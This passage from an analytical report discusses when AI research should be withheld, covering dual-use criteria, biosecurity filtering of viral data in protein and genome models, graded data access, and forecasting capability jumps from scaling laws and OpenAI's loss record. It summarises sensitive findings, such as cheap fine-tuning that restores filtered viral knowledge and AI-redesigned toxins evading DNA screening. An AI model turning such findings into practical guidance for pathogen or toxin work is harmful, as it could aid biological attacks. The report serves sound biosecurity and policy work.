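| Kind of output | Publish ideas, but restrict detailed data and finished tools. |
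| Subject matter | Restrict work on listed subjects, such as dangerous viruses. |
| Cost reduction | Restrict a method that makes powerful systems cheaper to build by more than a set factor. |

Some of these rules need far more judgement than others. An editor could check a paper against a list of subjects in minutes, but deciding whether it would help attackers more than defenders requires forecasting what both will do.

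### Absolute danger

*Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (Hagendorff, 2019) suggests rating a result from low to high on five features: how much harm it could do, how soon, how easily people can obtain the knowledge, how much skill they need to obtain it, and how aware others are of the danger. The harm rating runs from low for a result that could hurt a few individuals to high for one that could hurt whole societies. A high rating for skill makes misuse less likely, because only experts can obtain the knowledge, so a reviewer can't simply add up the ratings.

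Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026), in *The time window before biological AI spreads*, propose a criterion that is easier to apply. They would restrict a biological AI system when tests show that it has a specific dangerous function, such as the ability to get round a safeguard. The developer would also state in advance what has to happen before release. For example, companies that make DNA to order might first have to update the software that screens their orders. Together, these requirements keep the restriction narrow and let outsiders see when it should end.

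A test of absolute danger doesn't account for what is already available. Suppose anyone can download a model that completes a harmful task 60% of the time. A new model that completes it 61% of the time is just as dangerous, but withholding it would prevent almost no harm. As AI improves, more ordinary research would also exceed any fixed level of danger.

However, a fixed level avoids the slow drip problem that arose with GPT-2's staged release, because the developer would have to stop somewhere.

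### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

In international relations, the offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack compared with defending. Shevlane and Dafoe apply the idea to knowledge by comparing how much a publication would help people who want to cause harm with how much it would help those trying to prevent it. The balance depends mainly on whether people would discover the knowledge independently, how well they can absorb the work, whether a fix is available, and how hard it would be to spread that fix.

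Independent discovery matters because publication gives nothing to people who would have had the knowledge anyway. Attackers may discover it themselves or learn it from one another, and defenders may discover it too. For example, Facebook employed many AI researchers, so it might not have needed a published paper to understand a threat to its platform. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable attackers, such as governments, because many others have less talent and computing power. They also leave out the chance that another research group will publish the same result, which is the part of their framework that advocates of open publication dispute.

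Attackers also have to come across the work, understand it and obtain whatever else they need to use it. Some papers contain everything an attacker needs, while others take a large investment to apply. Work meant for defenders can help attackers too. Researchers used the detector for Grover, a fake-news generator, to remove the articles it recognised. The remaining articles were harder to detect unless the detector was trained on many of them. A propagandist with a copy of the detector could filter articles the same way.

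Whether publication helps defenders depends mostly on whether a fix exists. Publishing research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have helped more countries build nuclear weapons without helping anyone survive them. Research on viruses is a mixed case, because scientists can make vaccines against some viruses but still have none for HIV.

A fix may also be too expensive to apply widely. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete fix was for each building's owner to replace the locks with ones that had no master key. A website's owner, by contrast, can protect every user by changing the code once.

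Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a year and defenders stop 20% of them, so 80 succeed. Publishing a paper raises the number of attempts to 130 but gives defenders a fix that lets them stop 40%, so 78 succeed and publication has helped slightly. If the fix reaches only half of the possible victims, defenders stop 30% and 91 attempts succeed. Whether publication helps or harms therefore depends on how far the fix spreads, which the paper's authors may know little about.

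Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to assess a whole line of work instead of a single paper. Some critics of OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 said the model was too hard to steer to be useful for propaganda. But within months, other researchers had built models that users could steer by supplying a headline or other details, a development that an assessment of GPT-2 alone would have missed.

The framework covers only security. Publication also speeds up science and economic growth, and these benefits may justify publishing a result that helps attackers somewhat more than defenders.

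### The actors in the middle

Publication most helps people who are skilled enough to use a result but could not have found it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". The invented figures below show the chance that three kinds of attacker could use a result.

| Attacker | If researchers keep it secret | If they publish it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
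| Hobbyist | 0% | 5% | 5 points |
| Criminal group | 5% | 60% | 55 points |
| Large intelligence agency | 80% | 95% | 15 points |

The hobbyist gains little because the paper is too hard to use, and the agency gains little because it would probably have made the discovery anyway. Most of the difference publication makes comes from the criminal group.

Which groups a publication helps depends on what the researchers share. A brilliant scientific insight helps even very capable groups, since few of them would have had it. Code mainly helps less capable groups, because experts can write their own from the paper. Weights help anyone who has the skill to use a model but can't afford to train it.

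A large jump also increases the number of groups that publication helps. If a result requires the largest training run anyone has attempted, even wealthy groups could not have produced it soon on their own. The size of the jump is therefore a rough guide to how soon others would make the discovery independently, but not to whether defenders have a fix or how quickly they could spread one.

### Why AI differs from software security

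Computer security researchers usually publish the flaws they find, after giving the software's maker time to fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe think AI researchers borrowed this practice too readily. Attackers may well find a software flaw themselves, since finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery. Software flaws are also easier to fix than the social habits that many misuses of AI exploit.

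Software that detects AI-generated content helps only where it is practical to use. To catch criminals imitating a chief executive by phone, a company might have to monitor ordinary calls, pay for a lot of computing and accept false alarms. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research reduces security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does.

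They wrote this before AI models could find thousands of serious software flaws, and the case for openness in computer security has since weakened. Attackers are now more likely to find a flaw themselves, which is still a good reason to tell the software's maker quickly. But repairs have fallen behind, with 14% of Anthropic's reports to open-source maintainers leading to a fix. Trump and colleagues also conclude that models can find flaws faster than institutions can check and repair them. Publishing a fix has become riskier too, as the Firefox experiment with GLM-5.3 showed.

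Software flaws are still easier to fix than social habits, so part of Shevlane and Dafoe's contrast holds. But the contrast depends on where the weakness lies, not on whether the research involves AI. Defenders can respond to a model that finds software flaws with ordinary software repairs, even though the model is a product of AI research.

A study published in *Science* in October 2025 found a similar case in biology. Companies that make DNA to order use software to look for sequences that code for dangerous proteins. Wittmann and colleagues used AI to change the sequences of proteins such as the poison ricin in ways that might keep them working. They made more than 75,000 variants on a computer, according to heise online's *Study*, and submitted them to four screening systems. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) reports that the systems missed hundreds of potentially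 dangerous sequences. After the developers updated their software, each new version missed only a few percent. The researchers used another AI program to predict whether the variants would fold correctly, so the results don't show how many would have been poisonous.

The team treated the weakness like an unfixed software flaw. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the team worked confidentially with partners on tests and fixes for ten months and delayed publication until the fixes were in wide use. The delay had a clear purpose because a few developers could update the affected software.

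In June 2026, a White House order set up a voluntary scheme for AI developers to give the US government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release. Trump and colleagues consider 30 days useful for software but a poor guide to biological readiness. Most biological defences take longer than that. Assessing a model's biological risks may itself take weeks or months, and improving diagnostic tests or preparing hospitals would take further time.

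### Ideas, data and finished tools

Ovadya and Whittlestone classify research by how it could help someone cause harm. A product hazard is software that people can use directly, so it helps even those with little skill or a weak motive. A data hazard is detailed information, such as training data, code or a model, which helps people with some technical ability. An attention hazard can be just an idea, such as using a cloned voice for fraud. One project can create all three, and a rule based on the kind of output would let researchers publish some parts and withhold others.

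Hagendorff divides the options more finely, from least to most available: an idea, a concept paper, pseudocode (an outline of a program that a computer can't run), a detailed paper, training data, a trained model, source code and a finished product. A reviewer could allow publication up to a certain point on this list. But the order does not suit every result. Hagendorff ranks source code as more available than a trained model, although GPT-3's weights were much harder to reproduce than its code.

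The Science study shows how a graded release can work. The paper is public, but its most sensitive data and code are available only through IBBIS, a non-profit that works on biological safety. Researchers who want access give their name, institution and purpose. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and approved researchers sign an agreement on how they will use the material. IBBIS can make material public later if the danger falls. Microsoft paid for an endowment so that the service would not depend on yearly funding, and says it knows of no earlier case of a leading scientific journal endorsing this kind of arrangement.

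A rule about outputs is most useful after someone has decided that a project is dangerous. Otherwise, it would restrict every finished tool, even a spelling checker. The rule also works badly when the idea itself is dangerous, because withholding the code for a new training method protects very little if the method can be described in two sentences.

### Subject matter

Dangerous viruses are the clearest example of a restricted subject, and some developers of biological AI have left them out of their training data. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes a model trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. The team excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The model had high perplexity on the DNA of these viruses, and its predictions of how mutations affect the proteins of human viruses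 did not correlate with laboratory measurements. The team then released the weights, code and training data.

Because Evo 2's weights are public, other people can restore the missing knowledge. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, report that some of them trained the model further on viruses that infect humans. It became better at predicting the sequences of other such viruses and which variants of the virus that causes COVID-19 would escape immunity. They could not tell how much of the lost ability had returned, because nobody had trained a version of Evo 2 without the exclusion.

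Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Removing these proteins hardly affected how well the models predicted other proteins. For viral proteins, it lowered the correlation between the largest model's predictions about mutations and laboratory results by 0.124 (a correlation of 1 is perfect agreement). Most of the loss was in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and there was almost none in the family that includes influenza.

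Maiwald and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the missing viruses, which restored the lost performance for less than $80 of computing, even in the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so filtering might protect much larger models better. They measured what the models could predict about viruses, and no accepted test yet connects such scores to the ability to cause harm. Still, at these prices, leaving data out of an open-weight model of this size offers little protection. The researchers suggest controlling access to the models or to the data needed to restore the lost performance.

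In their own paper, they decided what to restrict by type of output, publishing the finding and the method in detail but withholding the weights, the selected data and the code for the further training. Withholding these probably makes misuse only slightly harder, because the protein sequences come from public databases and the paper describes the procedure. The warning is more valuable, because without it developers might trust filtering too much.

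Other teams have trained models on viruses and judged the models safe to publish. *Protein Set Transformer* describes its model of viral genomes as posing little risk, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in the training data infect humans. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* describes its models, which were trained partly on human pathogens, as less risky than Evo because they produce numerical summaries for analysis and are not designed to write new sequences.

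Maiwald and colleagues' results weaken both arguments. In their second-largest model, proteins from viruses that infect humans made up only 0.11% of the dataset. Removing these alone had nearly two-thirds as much effect on performance on viral proteins as removing 4.8% of the dataset, which included all viruses and their close relatives. A small share of the data can therefore matter a lot. Like the two virus models, their models were not designed to write sequences from scratch, but they could still predict the effects of mutations. The two virus models may well be harmless, but testing what they can do would give better evidence than either argument.

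### Graded controls on biological data

Bloomfield and colleagues propose controlling data before developers can train on it. Their scheme assigns data to one of five Biosecurity Data Levels based on what an AI system could learn from it.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers most biological data | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with records of who used what |
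| 2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals spread to new hosts, survive or avoid detection | Only for people who have proved their identity |
| 3 | How viruses that could infect humans spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of each use, inside a secure computing system |
| 4 | How to make potential pandemic viruses more transmissible, more harmful or better at escaping immunity | Screening in advance, inside a secure computing system |

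At the two highest levels, researchers would send their programs to the data instead of downloading it, and staff would check the results before they left the system. Models trained on the most hazardous material would have to stay inside the system. The controls would apply only to new data, and governments would lift them for a virus that was causing a serious outbreak. They would have to lift them quickly, because vaccine developers most need data about a virus while it is spreading.

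The proposal doesn't restrict existing data, so it would not have prevented Maiwald and colleagues' $80 repair, which used public sequences. Bloomfield and colleagues are more concerned about laboratory measurements that link a virus's genes to its behaviour, such as how easily each variant spreads. They assume that a model can't learn these links well from sequences alone, but acknowledge that some models already use only sequences to predict how well viruses thrive, and that the levels would need revision if this proved possible in general.

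The scope of the controls is also unsettled. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends matching access to risk for tools as well as data, but NTI says nobody has resolved whether controls on data should stop at human pathogens. Ars Technica's *Large genome models used to design new viruses* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers used genome models to design viruses that infect bacteria, and suggested preparing for a related AI that could design viruses that infect vertebrates. Under the proposed levels, data on viruses that infect bacteria would stay open. Maiwald and colleagues offer some support for that choice. When they removed data on only some families of viruses, the damage was largely limited to those families, so data on other viruses did not make up for the loss.

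Rules about subject matter can be hard to word clearly. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation feared the vague language of a new American policy would confuse scientists. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise older policies for asking scientists what they can "reasonably" anticipate, but their own definitions of the data levels use the same phrase. To fix this, they propose an independent board that would turn the definitions into lists of virus families, types of data and amounts.

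Rules based on subject can also apply to a model's answers. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether AI models refuse risky biology questions, divides biological knowledge into three sets. Models could refuse all questions about the riskiest set, answer questions about the middle set only for verified researchers, and answer questions about the rest for anyone.

Most machine learning has no equivalent of a list of dangerous viruses to restrict. The ordinary goal of a field may itself be dangerous once researchers achieve it, which Ovadya and Whittlestone call the conflation problem. For example, a program that converses convincingly can comfort lonely people or manipulate voters. Restricting research on convincing conversation would cover much of the research on language models.

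### Methods that make powerful systems cheaper

Suppose a university team finds a way to train any language model for a tenth of the usual cost, and demonstrates it by rebuilding a model that has been public for a year. Nobody has gained a new ability, so a rule that restricts research based on jumps in ability would allow publication. But a developer with a tenth of a leading company's budget could then afford to train a model as good as that company's best.

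By Epoch AI's best guess, and counting cheaper chips, a tenfold fall in cost normally takes about ten months. Publishing a method that cuts costs tenfold would make that reduction available immediately, which could cancel much of the lead a company gained by withholding its model's weights.

A rule about jumps could cover such methods by measuring cost as well as ability:

**jump in months = 12 × ln(cost reduction) ÷ ln(normal yearly reduction)**

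Excluding the effect of cheaper chips, Epoch AI's best guess for the normal reduction is tenfold a year, so a tenfold saving is a jump of 12 months. The jump would be 40 months if the normal reduction were twofold a year, and seven months if it were fiftyfold. A six-month threshold would cover the method in all three cases, but it would not cover a 5% saving, even though such savings compound.

There are good reasons to publish cheaper training methods. Universities and independent safety researchers can't afford the largest training runs, and a tenfold saving would let them study models that only companies can build now. The top companies might also regain their lead, because the same budget would buy them a better model. But their lead would not reduce the danger from models at the earlier level of ability, which many more groups could then afford to build.

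Restricting a cheaper method may also be difficult, because an employee can easily take a short description to another company. Companies already have a commercial reason to keep such methods secret, so a rule would mainly affect universities and non-profits. That could leave the savings with the richest developers and add to the overhang from hidden progress.

Methods that greatly reduce the cost of building a model deserve the same review before publication as methods that greatly improve a model's abilities. Withholding a model is effective only while few groups can afford to copy it, so publishing a method that makes copying cheap would remove that protection. Small savings are a harder case because a large share of ordinary research produces them, and all of it would need review.

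### Five examples

The table applies each rule to five imagined results, with limits of six months for a jump and threefold for a cost reduction.

The benchmark gain puts a coding model one month ahead of the trend. The scaled-up model uses a published recipe with ten times as much computing as the largest earlier run. If computing for the largest runs normally grows fourfold a year and the last record was set a year ago, the trend accounts for a factor of four, and the remaining factor of 2.5 puts the model about eight months ahead. The cheaper method came from the university team. The virus model is small, covers viruses that infect humans, and is no better than existing virus models. The test report gives the rate at which a withheld model breaks into simulated networks, but not how it does so.

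| Criterion | Small benchmark gain | Known recipe, ten times the compute | Tenfold cheaper training | Small virus model | Report of test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the jump | Publish | Restrict | Publish if measured by ability, restrict if measured by cost | Publish | Publish |
| Absolute danger | Publish | Restrict if tests find a dangerous ability | Publish | Restrict if it predicts dangerous traits well | Publish |
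| Offence-defence balance | Publish | Restrict if defenders need time to prepare | Unclear | Restrict if it helps attackers more than vaccine makers | Publish |
| Kind of output | Publish | Publish the paper, restrict the weights | Publish the idea, restrict the code | Publish the paper, restrict the weights | Publish |
| Subject matter | Publish | Publish | Publish | Restrict | Publish |
| Cost reduction | Publish | Publish | Restrict | Publish | Publish |

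The rules give the same answer for the benchmark gain, which is the most common kind of result, and for the test report, though their agreement on the report is less secure. Someone who cared only about attention hazards might object to the report, because announcing that a withheld model can break into networks shows rivals and attackers what is possible. A rule that restricted all information about a jump would also cover the report. That would usually be a mistake, because defenders need to know what is coming and the report gives attackers no method.

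The virus model is the clearest example of what a rule based only on jumps in capability would miss. It is small, cheap and worse than general-purpose models on almost every test, but it could still do harm by helping someone choose a more dangerous mutation. The rule based on subject matter would cover it, but would also restrict a harmless model trained on the same data, so reviewers would still need to test what the model can do.

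The cheaper method is the most contested result. It is harmless by itself, and attackers and defenders can both use it. Its effect on security depends on which models people build with it, so it is unclear whether the team should publish it under Shevlane and Dafoe's framework. Under the rule on outputs, the team would withhold the code and publish the idea, but publishing the idea behind a simple method would disclose nearly all of it.

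The case for withholding the scaled-up model depends on what it can do. The case is strong if the extra computing makes the model much better at attacking software. But a rule based only on jumps in capability would also restrict a model that had mainly improved at translating poetry, which would be needless. The same rule could hold back a large advance in repairing software flaws, which defenders would want immediately, although they would first have to check that attackers could not use it to find flaws.

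These disagreements suggest using the simpler rules to choose results for review and the offence-defence balance to decide what happens to them. Out of a thousand papers, a reviewer might pick 20 on listed subjects, five with large cost reductions and five with large jumps, and examine those 30 closely. This would still miss easy-to-use tools built from older research, like the websites that let anyone generate a realistic face, so the reviewer would also have to look at finished tools.

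## Can a jump be predicted before the training run?

A lab that saw a jump coming could decide in advance who would have access and tell defenders what to expect. A reviewer who selects results by the size of the jump could measure it once the model exists, but by then somebody could steal the weights, employees know what worked and may take that to a rival, and the lab wants to earn back what it spent. Labs can forecast a model's loss fairly well from smaller runs, but they are much worse at forecasting what the model will be able to do. In 2026, OpenAI's loss also fell far faster than its earlier trend would have suggested.

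### How loss depends on compute

A scaling law is a formula for how a model's loss falls as its developer puts more resources into training. A common form is a power law:

**L = E + a × C⁻ᵇ**

L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can always guess the next word of a text. More compute can remove the rest of the loss, a × C⁻ᵇ, where a sets its size and b sets how fast it shrinks. Researchers write similar terms for the number of weights and the amount of training text.

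Suppose that E is 0.5, b is 0.1 and a small model has a loss of 1.0. More compute could then remove at most 0.5 of that loss. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the removable part by 10⁻⁰·¹, or about 0.79, so the loss falls to 0.90 with ten times the compute, 0.82 with a hundred times and 0.75 with a thousand times. Each tenfold increase lowers the loss by less than the one before.

On a graph with logarithmic scales, the removable part of the loss forms a straight line. A lab can train several cheap models and extend a line through their results to predict the loss of a much larger run. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety plans, traces the research behind this method. In 2017, Hestness and colleagues found roughly this pattern for translation, language modelling and image classification. In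 2020, Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and colleagues found that trends for language models held across a range of about a million to one.

The line describes one recipe for training. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues re-estimated the 2020 figures, which let developers train better models with the same compute. A new model design also has its own line, as happened when the design behind today's language models replaced an older one. A scaling law therefore forecasts what more compute will do if nothing else changes.

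Loss is easier to forecast than a particular ability because it is an average over many tokens, most of which have nothing to do with that ability. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and that a new model gives the right answer a probability of 90% where the old model gave it 10%. The loss on those tokens falls by ln(9), or about 2.2. The average loss falls by only 0.0002, so the improvement in arithmetic would not be noticeable on the loss curve.

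Like loss, a model's average score over many tests is easier to predict than its score on a single task. Shah and colleagues report that Gadre and colleagues predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the compute needed to train the model. Owen's forecasts for two broad sets of tests were less accurate, missing by up to 20 percentage points in either direction when he extrapolated to ten times the compute. Scores on individual tasks were often not predictable at all.

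*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that a lower loss does not guarantee more right answers. Suppose one model always gives the right token a probability of 40% and every other token less. Its top choice is always right, and its loss is 0.92. A second model gives the right token a probability of 99% four times in five, but the fifth time it gives the right token 20% and prefers a wrong one. Its top choice is wrong a fifth of the time, yet its loss is only 0.33. Large models from the same developer rarely differ so neatly, so the example is a reason to be cautious about small differences in loss, but not to ignore large ones.

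### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if small models lack it, large models have it, and nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the small models' results. On many tasks, models scored no better than chance until they reached a certain size, when scores rose sharply. If abilities do arrive this way, a new model's abilities could surprise a lab even if the model follows the lab's scaling law exactly.

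Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps were surprising mostly because of how the tests were scored. Most of the apparent jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, were on tests that used multiple choice or gave credit only for an exact match. When they gave partial credit instead, for instance by counting how many characters an answer had wrong, scores rose more smoothly and predictably. In 2024 they added that multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast partly because they depend on how a model spreads probability over the wrong options, as well as on how much it gives the right one.

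Ruan and colleagues also attributed apparent jumps to too few data points. Testing only five models spread over a huge range of sizes can make gradual improvement look sudden. Using results from many families of models, they predicted abilities that Wei and colleagues had classed as emergent. Ruan and colleagues also found that a single underlying factor, something like general competence, rose smoothly over a 100,000-fold range of compute.

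By 2025, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind thought that dramatic emergence was rare. They searched the literature and found that on most tasks with reported emergence, the score had risen by no more than 50 points. In only a few cases did they find that a model had gone from chance to above 90%. One was GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems, and another was GPT-4 on a test meant to trip up language models. Both jumps followed a roughly tenfold or greater increase in compute, so a model of intermediate size might have given some warning.

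The sceptics have good evidence about how to measure progress, but much of it is retrospective. Schaeffer and colleagues already knew on which tasks performance had jumped when they looked for a score that rose more smoothly. It is unclear whether a lab would have chosen the same task and score before the training run.

### Thirty tokens in a row

Suppose an answer is 30 tokens long and every token has to be right. If the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p³⁰. Since the loss on a token is −ln p, this gives:

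**full-answer score = e^(−30 × loss per token)**

| Accuracy per token | Loss per token | Full answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 74% |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 97% |

When accuracy per token rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the chance of getting a full 30-token answer right rises from about 4% to 74%. For a 300-token answer, nearly the same jump comes later, between 0.99 and 0.999. Steady gains in reliability can therefore produce a series of sudden successes on longer and longer tasks.

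Someone who needs the whole answer to be correct can reasonably call this jump real. A program with one wrong character in 30 may not run, and the harm to a bank from a successful attack is no smaller because the attacker's earlier attempts were 90% correct. Shah and colleagues concede that people usually care about the score that jumps, not the related score that changes more smoothly, and that it is unclear whether anyone can predict one from the other.

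In the simple case above, a jump can be predicted, but a small error in the forecast loss produces a large error in the predicted score. Suppose a lab forecasts a loss of 0.03 per token on the task, give or take 0.02. Its best guess for the full-answer score is 41%, but the range runs from 22% to 74%, so the lab can't tell whether the model will usually fail or usually succeed. Real tasks are more complicated, because one mistake makes others more likely and a model can sometimes correct its own mistakes.

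Testers can get earlier warning by letting a model try many times. At 0.80 accuracy per token, it would succeed about once in 800 attempts, so a test with 100 attempts would probably record no successes, while one with 10,000 would record about a dozen. A rise from 0.1% to 4% would then be visible as a fortyfold improvement, long before most people would call the model capable. For long tasks, though, running that many attempts may cost too much. With GPT-4, OpenAI used another method, forecasting only on problems that every earlier model had solved at least once, but this leaves out abilities that no model has yet shown. Some tasks, including writing programs that pass a set of tests, have no obvious smooth score to use instead.

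So the jump is real for the user, and the measurement argument shows only that it may be predictable. A publication rule should use the score that matters to the user, while forecasters should track the smoother score.

### How often technologies jump

Another way to estimate the chance of a jump is to look at how often other technologies have jumped. AI Impacts searched history for extremely rapid progress on measures that people were trying hard to improve. According to Shah and colleagues, the study documents several events that each advanced at least one measure by more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. Because an extensive search found so few, AI Impacts concluded that such a jump in AI was relatively unlikely. It did not find the arguments for treating AI as a special case compelling, but it did not rule them out.

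This base rate has two weaknesses. First, a search for jumps doesn't show how many technologies could have jumped and didn't. Second, how large an improvement must be to count as a hundred-year jump depends on the earlier trend. A 10% improvement is a century of progress for a record that rises by 0.1% a year, but less than two months of progress for one that doubles every year. AI improves so fast that a model could cause widespread alarm while being well under a year ahead of the trend, as Claude Mythos Preview was on Epoch AI's central estimate. The rarity of hundred-year jumps is therefore little help in estimating how often seven-month jumps will happen.

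Shah and colleagues also give a reason for expecting jumps to be rare. Companies spend billions of dollars a year on improving AI, and thousands of researchers divide the work into many smaller problems. If progress requires solving all of them, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If the solutions can replace one another, total progress is a sum of many contributions, and one lucky team changes the sum only slightly. With a hundred equal contributions, a team that triples its own adds 2% to the total. Researchers also take the easy gains first, which makes a single decisive insight harder to find later.

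The argument is more convincing for research than for finished models. A lab doesn't train a new large model for every 1% improvement. It saves up improvements for the next large training run, so finished models can improve in jumps even when research advances smoothly.

Shah and colleagues allow exceptions. A new paradigm could create a new set of problems with its own rate of progress, and a radically different training technique could beat the current one by a wide margin within the same paradigm. They find threshold effects the most persuasive argument for future jumps. Several abilities might become possible at once when a model's reasoning becomes coherent enough. Chain-of-thought prompting, for instance, starts to help only in models above a certain size. But they note that performance with the technique still improves smoothly with scale, and they expect such thresholds to matter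 little overall.

Their claim is about progress relative to inputs (compute, data and research effort), not progress over calendar time. If AI systems take over AI research and do ten years' work in one, ability could keep the same relationship to effort and still jump within that year. Defenders such as hospitals and software maintainers would experience this as a jump, because they would not speed up along with the labs.

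Shah and colleagues would also tolerate some surprises if they are infrequent, confined to a narrow ability, and not so large that a model goes from completely incapable to reliably capable in one step. They reason that the worst harms need complex plans and therefore reliable execution. Mythos Preview would probably have met the condition on size. It exploited 17% of the flaws in ExploitGym, compared with 2% for its predecessor, which is a big improvement but far from reliable. However, the reasoning about reliability applies less well to hacking, because an attacker can try a thousand flaws and needs only a few of the attempts to work.

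### The fall in OpenAI's loss

In November 2026, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, giving outsiders a rare chance to compare these expectations with a leading company's own figures. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and behave well. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepted that the record would show competitors where the company stood, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

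OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models trained since GPT-3.5 on the same small collection of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists several of the losses, and 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026) gives the loss for an unreleased model. The last column converts each loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the correct tokens.

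| Model | Loss | Probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Unreleased internal model | 0.732 | 48% |

Pretraining loss fell very unevenly. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later, and then improved sharply. METR, a research group that tests AI models, fitted two straight lines to the record. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. At the new rate, loss falls by 0.117 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. The exact ratio is uncertain, and *METR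 föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) gives METR's range as four to ten, depending on how one fits the lines.

If compute grows steadily, a scaling law predicts the opposite, because each further increase in compute reduces loss by less. But this mismatch does not prove that OpenAI's scaling law failed, because the record shows loss by date, not by compute, which is what a scaling law uses to predict it. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wanted to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis.

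Without that chart, people outside OpenAI can only guess at E and b, and the explanation for a fall in loss depends on those guesses. Suppose a model's loss is 0.9 and falls by 0.156 in a year. If E is 0.4 and b is 0.15, twelve times the compute would explain the fall. If E is 0.6 and b is 0.1, it would take about 1,500 times the compute. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. So under the first guess, a big increase in spending could explain much of the fall, while under the second, most of it must have come from better algorithms and data.

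Some of the contrast may also come from the measurement. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out. OpenAI changed its tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokeniser makes longer tokens, each one is harder to predict, and the loss per token can stay flat while the model improves. That would make progress before 2026 look slower than it was, but it would not explain why loss fell so much afterwards.

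### Who saw it coming

Raschka argued in 2025 that pretraining was not levelling off, only getting less attention than reinforcement learning. Raschka was right about the direction but did not forecast a sevenfold change in speed. OpenAI staff presumably had forecasts from their smaller runs, but outsiders had little evidence until November, nine months after the trend changed.

The usual measures of ability would not have revealed the jump either. According to Techkoll, neither the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, nor METR's own index shows a break to match the one in loss. Three METR researchers suggested a possible explanation on 5 December. They said models also differ in how well they use a long stretch of output to reach an answer, and OpenAI's models may have improved mostly in this way before 2026 and mostly in pretraining since, leaving the overall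 rate of improvement much the same.

Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, as saying that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. OpenAI now expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68. A successor to the model at 0.732 would enter that range in about two and a half months at the new rate, compared with nearly a year and a half at the old one. Neither estimate shows what the abilities will be.

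### A step or a steeper slope

These two dates are far apart because OpenAI's record fits more than one account of 2026. If the fall was a one-time drop, the company made up for lost time and the old, slower pace may return. If it was the start of a faster decline, models will go on improving at the new rate.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues for a step. By this account OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its next big model, known as Spud, appeared in about March 2026, close to the bend in METR's graph. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The lab also had spare compute that it could now put to use, and the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 left enough time for another large run. gw does not claim to have proved this, but thinks it is the explanation that others have to beat.

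If gw is right, 2026 is an example of the overhang that hidden progress can produce, although technical trouble rather than secrecy caused the delay. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warn in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a limit on pre-training loss could produce another overhang, because labs would keep finding better algorithms and could use them all once the limit was lifted.

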